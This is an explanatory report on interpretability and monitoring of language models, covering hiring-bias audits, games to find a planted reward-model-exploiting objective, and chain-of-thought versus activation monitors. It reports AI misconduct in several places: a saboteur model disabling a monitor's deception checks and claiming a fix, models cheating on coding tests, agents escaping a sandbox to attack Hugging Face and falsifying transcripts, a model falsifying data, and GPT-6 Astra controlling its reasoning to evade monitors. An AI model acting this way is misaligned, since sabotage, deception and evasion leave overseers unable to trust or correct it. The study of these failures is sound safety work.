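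Besides internal readings, Anthropic relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outside organisations, according to Help Net Security. It accepts that the models' suspicion of tests makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its methods for measuring this awareness imperfect.

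Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", the largest recent change in the company's overall assessment. The card attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The increase did not come from reading activations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

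## Finding hidden biases and concealed objectives

When a company uses a language model to screen job applicants, each rejection can seem reasonable by itself, and a bias appears only when someone compares many decisions. Researchers can measure such a bias by counting decisions, without reading the model's activations. A concealed objective, a goal that a model pursues but denies having, is harder to study because researchers seldom know that a model has one unless they put it there themselves. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models they have deliberately trained to misbehave.

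### Hiring decisions that depend on race and sex

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on 111 real résumés from people in information technology. The prompt told the model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate, and it included one of four warnings against discrimination. The researchers changed the names so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or white candidate, or from a man or a woman.

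With this simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about two percentage points or less in all four open models. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. At that gap, a model that invited 500 of 1,000 candidates with white-associated names would invite 610 with the same résumés and Black-associated names.

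GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) The gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

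The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a scenario where it interviewed Black and female candidates at rates 10–11 percentage points higher. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the demographic signal, but its reasoning never mentioned this.

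Removing names does not solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, the models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige, so this comparison alone can't show what the models were responding to.

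### Neutralising race and gender in the activations

Karvonen and Marks next tried to remove the bias from inside the model. At each layer, they found one direction for race and another for gender by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's on artificial texts about decisions such as hiring and lending. They scaled the directions because some numbers in an activation vary much more than others.

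Ablating these directions would set the amount of "race" in every activation to zero, but zero may be a value that the model never normally produces. In early tests, this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. The researchers instead set the amount to the midpoint between the two groups, a method called affine concept editing. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint, each activation *v* becomes:

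*v′ = v − (v·u − b) u*

Suppose *u* is (1, 0), and the average activation's component along *u* is 6 for one group and 2 for the other. The midpoint is 4, so the activations (5, 3) and (2, 3) both become (4, 3). Ablation would have turned both into (0, 3).

The researchers applied this edit at every layer and token while the model ran. It reduced the gaps on all four open models, to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in every case. It also worked on the anonymous résumés with college affiliations, even though the race direction came from texts that stated race or suggested it through names. This is the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges and used it.

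The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure how much ability the models lost. Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5. The Gemma-3 models lost more, with a drop of 1.1 points for the 27-billion-parameter version and 3.7 for the 12-billion one, whose score fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. In settings without bias, the edit changed the share of candidates the models accepted by at most 1.8 points, so it did not work by making them accept or reject everyone.

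This edit works in real time and changes how the model handles every application, but it does not show which decisions would otherwise have been unfair. An employer who rents a commercial model usually cannot use this edit or a probe. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description.

### Testing whether the model used what it represents

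A probe for an applicant's race would presumably raise an alarm on almost every application, even in a model that treats everyone alike. To find out whether race influenced a decision, someone has to change the applicant's race and keep everything else the same.

Karvonen and Marks changed the candidate's name and found that the decision depended on apparent race or gender. When they edited the activations, the gap between groups nearly vanished, which showed that the effect passed through the directions they had found. An employer could apply the name test to individual applicants by submitting each résumé twice under different names, which doubles the computation but requires no access to activations. The test would miss a bias triggered by a college or a hobby unless the employer changed that too.

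If changing a name changes the decision, the model might be reacting to race itself or to something it associates with race, such as schooling or experience. *PopResume* (2026) points out that tests of this kind reveal a disparity but can't separate the paths that lead to it. They also break the natural relationships between a person's background and the rest of their résumé. The paper proposes a set of résumés that keeps those relationships, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each path.

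*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that steering models along a direction for expertise noticeably changed whom they hired, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. The researchers conclude that tests of behaviour often underestimate the distinctions a model represents. But some of those distinctions may have no effect on hiring, in which case an auditor who read only the activations would overestimate the unfairness.

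Newer behavioural audits disagree about how large the bias is and whom it favours. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés set in Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies and activities. They favoured résumés associated with Chinese or Caucasian men over those associated with Malay or Indian women. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias and may have worsened it in some models.

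*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), by contrast, found little or no average bias between groups when models had a clear job description, which most of Karvonen and Marks's prompts lacked. But differences in particular cases can be large even when the average is small. One model, Nemotron, gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under names associated with Hispanic men and 85 under names associated with South Asian women. A direction that removes bias for one job and country may therefore need testing again for others.

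### A contest to find a concealed objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to hide. The objective they chose, which could arise in ordinary training, was to exploit the mistakes of the reward model, a second model that scores the first model's answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the team planted this motive in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could do harm, such as a reluctance to advise people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe would still have to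 discover that the model was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the teams' techniques included tests of the model's behaviour, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data. Success depended heavily on having samples of that data, and the team without them failed. The data included documents that nearly stated the objective. Four teams are also too few to establish how much the interpretability tools contributed.

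People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built automated auditors, language models that can question the target, use tools on it and start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended on both interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

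The interpretability tool in those tests was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own training data, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the target's training data.

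### Repeating the audit without the training data

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that contained none of the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original contest. They gave it different combinations of tools and counted an audit as successful if the report established that the target had learned that its habits matched documented biases of reward models.

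Agents with an NLA found this root cause even when they could not see any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA over the answer. Some explanations described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". These mentions were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

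SAEs did not reliably help agents, whatever other tools they had. The SAEs had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA, by contrast, helped agents explain the biases but did not help them find significantly more.

When agents could search only the first-stage training data, which included the invented documents, they did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and looked mainly there. The NLA improved these agents' results.

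The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never mentioned reward models. Anthropic's NLAs for other Claude models read at about that depth, so an auditor who chose the same depth here could have missed the root cause. An auditor working on a new model would not have earlier work to show which layer to choose.

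Two features of the experiment make the NLA's success harder to interpret. The NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it inherited the target's knowledge of the Oxford paper and might have mentioned the paper without finding it in the activation. An auditor might not mind, since the clue would still have come from the target's weights. The researchers also changed the grading rules used in the 2025 tests because they thought those rules gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. They checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports, but the change favours tools that supply such evidence.

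### Words that appear before the answer

The Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words, is a quicker way to examine the same model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test with three kinds of prompt: neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that could trigger a planted habit, such as asking for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. The researchers applied the lens at the start of each response and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words.

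These words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, and most often on those that could trigger a habit. They never appeared in a comparison model trained without the objective. The logit lens, an older method, found neither word in the misaligned model. Since even an arithmetic question could bring up "reward", an auditor would not have to guess which question reveals the objective.

The researchers also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its developers had first trained it on invented documents describing particular ways to cheat, then rewarded it for success at real coding tasks. It began cheating often and misbehaving in other ways it had not been directly trained to. Later safety training improved its conduct in ordinary chat but not in longer coding work.

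The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were among the top ten read from the model's activations on 40 ordinary coding requests. One request was for a program to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. When they made the response begin with "I" and read the activation at that word, the lists were full of such words. The words hardly appeared in a comparison model that had neither read the documents nor practised the coding tasks. None of the models showed the signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed it.

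The words were already common after the model read the documents, before it was rewarded for any cheating. They became more common with the coding practice and less common, though still present, after safety training. The lens may therefore partly detect that a model has learned to describe itself as a cheat, whether or not it often cheats. The researchers also knew what was wrong with both models when they chose which words to count. An auditor who did not know would have to notice "reward" in a list of mostly words such as "chat" and "assistant".

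### When questioning the model works better

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models. Each model was a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it.

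They then trained the models not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before this step, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role, for example by asking it to continue a plain text or write the user's next message. These tools did not read activations, and they raised the success rate to between 52%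 and 58%.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only on the easiest models. The table shows the average change in success rate when the auditor had one of these five tools in addition to conversation.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | 6.7 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
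| Conversations demonstrating it | About the same | 3.8 points lower |

A tool can lower the success rate by producing false leads. One of the five tools steered the target towards honesty, and the target often admitted to faults it did not have. With this tool, the auditor succeeded only 22.3% of the time. In other cases, the auditor failed to understand a real clue from the tool. For example, in a model that cheated on coding tests, an SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

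Activation tools clearly helped in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, conversation alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. An SAE raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, raised it to 14. But two of the tools that used only varied prompts reached 15. None of the activation tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the auditor had these models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the hidden behaviour.

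AuditBench did not include NLAs, so these results do not contradict the NLA's success in the other audit. But they suggest that any claim for a new tool should include a comparison with asking the model many well-chosen questions.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A planted fault gives researchers an answer to check against, but it may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations. A fault that developed gradually over ordinary training might be spread across more of them. The models trained on documents were also much easier to audit than those trained on conversations. The contest's model and the cheating programmer were both trained on invented documents, so the NLA and Jacobian-lens results come from the kind of model that auditing tools tend to work best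 on.

Some planted faults are also easy to find because the model doesn't try to hide them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work openly and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported the problem fixed. A researcher using an automated auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours from their behaviour alone.

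On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when it averaged its scores over many test conversations. It missed them partly because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs would have been trivial to spot beside better-behaved models. A tool's measured success can therefore depend on the comparison models as much as on the planted fault.

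The cheating programmer is closer to a natural case, since its wider misconduct developed without direct training. The hiring bias is more natural still, because nobody planted it and the models had even been told not to discriminate. Researchers could be sure the bias was there because they knew which detail to change and could count the decisions that changed with it. For a concealed objective that nobody planted, an auditor would first have to guess what to change.

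## Reading activations compared with reading what the model writes

Many models reason in writing before they answer. The main alternative to reading activations is to have a second model read this chain of thought for signs of misconduct. This works partly because models are often open about what they are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives examples of misbehaving models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during programming tasks, and found that this can catch cheating far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

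### Coverage, cost and legibility

When a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning flags a sentence about disabling a test, a reviewer can read the sentence and decide whether the alarm is justified. A probe produces only a score, so the reviewer still has to read the transcript to find out what happened. A text monitor can also look for many kinds of misconduct at once, while a probe detects only the property its engineers trained it on. OpenAI uses text monitors to look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and several other problems.

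A chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to read when a model answers without reasoning first, but a monitor of activations still does, because the model computes them for every token of the prompt, reasoning and answer. Outsiders may have access to neither the chain of thought nor the activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

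Probes also need much less computation than monitors that read text, because they reuse activations the model has already produced. OpenAI uses software tools to monitor all of Astra's work, for outside customers as well as its own staff, and acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this takes significant computation. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors, they had the probes score every step, but in one of their two test environments they had most of the text monitors score only every fourth step and the last one to save money.

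This saving may matter more than any extra information in the activations, because the monitors that Oldfield and colleagues tested gained very little from the activations that had produced an answer.

Both kinds of monitor raise false alarms. OpenAI's text monitor rates the severity of misconduct from 0 to 4 and reserves 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, only false positives and artificial tests have received a 4.

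### Causes that the written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the process that led to the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model's answer changes to the hinted one, the hint probably influenced the model, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than half the time. Similarly, in the hiring experiments described earlier, the models' decisions changed with a candidate's apparent race, but their reasoning never mentioned race.

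Models also leave out causes of their answers when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked if one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the order of the rivers is reversed, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the arguments probably led to "yes". Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

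Newer measurements of faithfulness depend heavily on the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models that anyone can download and rated 69.7% of their reasoning as faithful with one judge and 82.6% with another. Both figures are much higher than Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the models and methods differ, so the gap is weak evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

In a recent OpenAI test named "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", GPT-6 Astra's reasoning omitted a cause of its answers. A change to the prompt shifted the answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the change. Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have missed some influences that the model disclosed to the user.

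A model may be able to use a hint without mentioning it, but it may need to write out the steps of a long task to complete it. Evidence that a model omits hints therefore does not show that it could omit a complicated plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes the need to write out reasoning from a mere tendency to do so, and acknowledges that nobody knows how much each has contributed to the successes of monitoring so far. If the tendency weakened, monitors could still catch misconduct difficult enough to require written reasoning.

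Faithful reasoning is also useful only if the monitor understands it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats this as a separate requirement, because a monitor can misjudge a plan even when the model describes it accurately and plainly.

### A probe at every token of the reasoning

A model's reasoning can look safe even when the answer that follows is harmful. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found such a mismatch in 3–12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They therefore trained probes on the activations during the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be harmful. They used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had another model, WildGuard, label the answers.

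At each token, small networks convert the activations from several layers into lists of learned numbers. The probe remembers the highest value that each number has reached so far. If *z_i* is the list for token *i* at one layer, the probe's list at token *t* is:

*z̄_t = max(z_1, z_2, …, z_t), taken separately for each number*

Suppose each token's list has two numbers. The probe stores the highest value so far in each position, multiplies the two stored values by 2 and −1, and adds the results to get a score. If the first token's list is (0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.8. If the next token's list is (0.3, 0.9), the stored values become (0.5, 0.9) and the score falls to 0.1. The score can therefore fall even though the stored values never do. The score also changes more smoothly than that of a probe that reads one token at a time, whose probability moved by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring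 tokens.

The probabilities at successive tokens form a trajectory. The researchers trained another small classifier on features of its shape, in six groups:

- summary statistics, such as the average and highest probability
- the overall trend, including how far the probability falls after a peak
- differences between the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning
- sudden changes where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins
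- the number of peaks and how long the probability stays high
- the position of the highest value, and how the reasoning compares with the prompt

The researchers also had three language models read the written reasoning and predict whether the answer would be harmful. The best of these judges averaged an AUROC of 0.82 across the seven models, compared with 0.96 for a probe that gave one score for the prompt and reasoning together. This comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained and tested it on labels from WildGuard. They do not report training the judges this way.

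They then compared the trajectory with the single reading in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where the single reading had an AUROC below 0.70, the trajectory raised it by an average of 0.217. Where the single reading already worked well, the trajectory had little room to improve on it. On one test with Qwen3-14B, for example, the AUROC rose only from 0.959 to 0.967.

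Some of the largest gains were over probes that did worse than guessing. A probe on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had an AUROC of 0.307 on an unfamiliar dataset, so it usually gave harmful cases lower scores than harmless ones. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.693 without using the trajectory. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802, or 0.933 after training on examples from the new dataset. The trajectory still seems to have added information, but part of the improvement may have come from correcting the probe's backwards ranking.

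For safety, the most important cases are those in which the reasoning and the answer don't match, such as when a harmful answer follows safe-looking reasoning. The single-reading probe and the trajectory probe each caught only about 40% of these cases at a false positive rate of 5%. The trajectory probe did slightly better in six of eight comparisons, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

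How early a live monitor could raise an alarm depends on the kind of problem it is meant to detect. For mistakes in mathematics, the trajectory was nearly as informative after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end, and the most useful features measured how erratically the probability moved. Accuracy for harmful answers improved gradually, and the most useful features measured where the probability settled. A monitor for harm would therefore work best near the end of the reasoning, which is still before the user sees an answer.

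The advice on how to combine tokens is less settled. The conference abstract of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, which covers four models, reports that averaging over tokens gave almost random results. In the full paper, which covers seven, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.91, nearly as high as the 0.93 from taking the maximum. An operator should therefore test both methods on their own model.

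### Asking the model about itself

A model's account of its own state is a third source of evidence. Researchers usually can't check such an account, but they can if they have injected a concept into the model's activations. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in 2025 and found that models could at least sometimes detect and describe the injected concepts. The lightning experiment described earlier used the same idea.

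Testing whether a model notices a concept injected into its activations requires control trials in which the researchers inject nothing. A model that always claims to notice something would have a 100% hit rate and a 100% false alarm rate. Asking the model to name the concept makes a lucky guess less likely, but adding the direction for "lightning" makes a model more likely to write that word whether or not it has noticed anything. A report of an intrusion is therefore better evidence if the model makes it before naming the concept.

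Detection that works only sometimes can't serve as an alarm, because a model that reports nothing may have failed to notice. Admitting misconduct is also different from noticing a planted word. When Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo questioned Astra afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or failed to correct them.

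Asking a model a question can be useful even when its answer is false. The output probabilities of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models, for example, helped to identify the models' false denials. An auditor who can see those probabilities can learn more from a question than a user who sees only the answer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents built on two of the models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised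 board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators worked mainly from text: about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. These sources let them study the agents' motives as well as their actions. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the software that scored their work operated, and some joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI also found the models "highly explicit" when reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer. A probe for cyberattacks could have flagged the activity, but its score would not have shown this motive.

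The text was not fully reliable evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though it saw no large-scale falsification. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see, so the two organisations may be describing different records.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing credit for this. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, including inventing differences between two datasets. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

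Neither METR nor OpenAI lists activations among the evidence it describes. METR names the transcripts and messages as its main sources, and OpenAI describes reviewing chains of thought, actions and final outputs. METR could not run the internal research model that led the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to OpenAI's own researchers. Researchers with access to a model's weights can recover its activations by running a stored transcript back through the model. OpenAI could in principle have done this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still in use.

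OpenAI was not running its current chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests. It claims the system would have detected the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but it is OpenAI's own judgement after the event, and OpenAI gives no false positive rate with the claim.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool detected unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the test and found that agents were using a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

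Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that finding misconduct in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions. In OpenAI's later tests of Astra on about 54,000 simulated coding tasks, the company's monitor rated 13.6% of the tasks severity 1 or 2 and 0.063% severity 3. At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 136,000 minor flags and 630 serious ones. A team could review the serious flags by hand but would need software to sort through the rest.

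### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's main tests, Astra performs a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced the answer or whether a program cheated. The score essentially multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score 0.

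OpenAI compared monitors that could see different parts of Astra's work:

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the difference disappeared, though Astra still did worse on two tests. The improvement for actions is partly misleading, because in one test Astra was worse than its predecessor at hiding what it had done.

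Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI measured this by instructing models to write their chain of thought in a particular form, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning this well might also be able to keep evidence out of it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection.

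OpenAI gives two reasons for reassurance. It found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing its reasoning down. Astra was also flagged less often for misconduct on the simulated coding tasks, with 34 flags at severity 3 or above compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, those flags come from a monitor that reads the reasoning and actions together, and that kind of monitor also works less well on Astra, so some of the difference could be misconduct that it missed.

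OpenAI reports that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when it is prevented from reasoning in text. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold.

Fortune reported in September that Astra uses a looped design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. Some outside experts were more concerned that competitors would extend the technique until models' reasoning became unreadable than that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design change did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

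OpenAI is now investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including activation monitoring. McKenzie and colleagues had already proposed combining the two methods. A probe does not require a model to write anything, but developers need labelled examples of misconduct to train it and set its threshold. OpenAI found many of its recent examples by reading chains of thought, so examples may become harder to collect if models write down less of their reasoning.

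## How interpretability claims are tested, and how they have fared

Before a company relies on readings of its model's activations, it needs to know whether the method could have produced equally convincing results by chance. Researchers can check this by applying the method to an untrained network or comparing it with a simpler method. They can also change the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, repeat the experiment under other conditions, or predict a result before seeing it.

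### Randomised copies of a model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. The paper proposes running the same analysis on copies of the model whose weights researchers have randomised. If *k* of *B* copies score at least as well as the real model, the probability of getting such a result from a random network is estimated as:

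*p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)*

If 3 of 100 copies did as well as the real model, *p* would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual limit of 0.05, but only if none of them does as well as the real model.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the average activation over each text. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The later layers came closer to doing so. A randomised model still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can presumably learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

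Other findings passed the test, at least in part. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better on BERT than on the randomised copies, but only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. This time they randomised the layers but kept the starting vectors, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the randomised ones, so the model had added some geographical information to what was in the starting vectors.

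A probe that fails this control can still be a useful alarm, since a classifier that has learned only which words are suspicious can flag suspicious text. But its success would not show that it had detected anything about the model's reasoning. The control is also practical for large models, because instead of randomising every weight, researchers can shuffle the training labels or apply a random rotation to the activations, neither of which requires retraining the model.

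### Random dictionaries and implausible explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a different control, because its dictionary of features could look meaningful even if training had barely shaped it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with three restricted versions. One kept the features' directions fixed at random values. Another fixed the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active. The third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move but kept their similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or higher, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

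The soft-frozen version nearly matched a fully trained SAE. When a language model predicted features' activity from short descriptions, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The soft-frozen version did at least as well at editing single facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. In one test of how well single features detect concepts, even the version with fixed random directions matched the full SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

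However, the soft-frozen version leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with an unrelated concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The two stricter versions did clearly worse on some measures. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a full SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing facts, compared with about 0.73.

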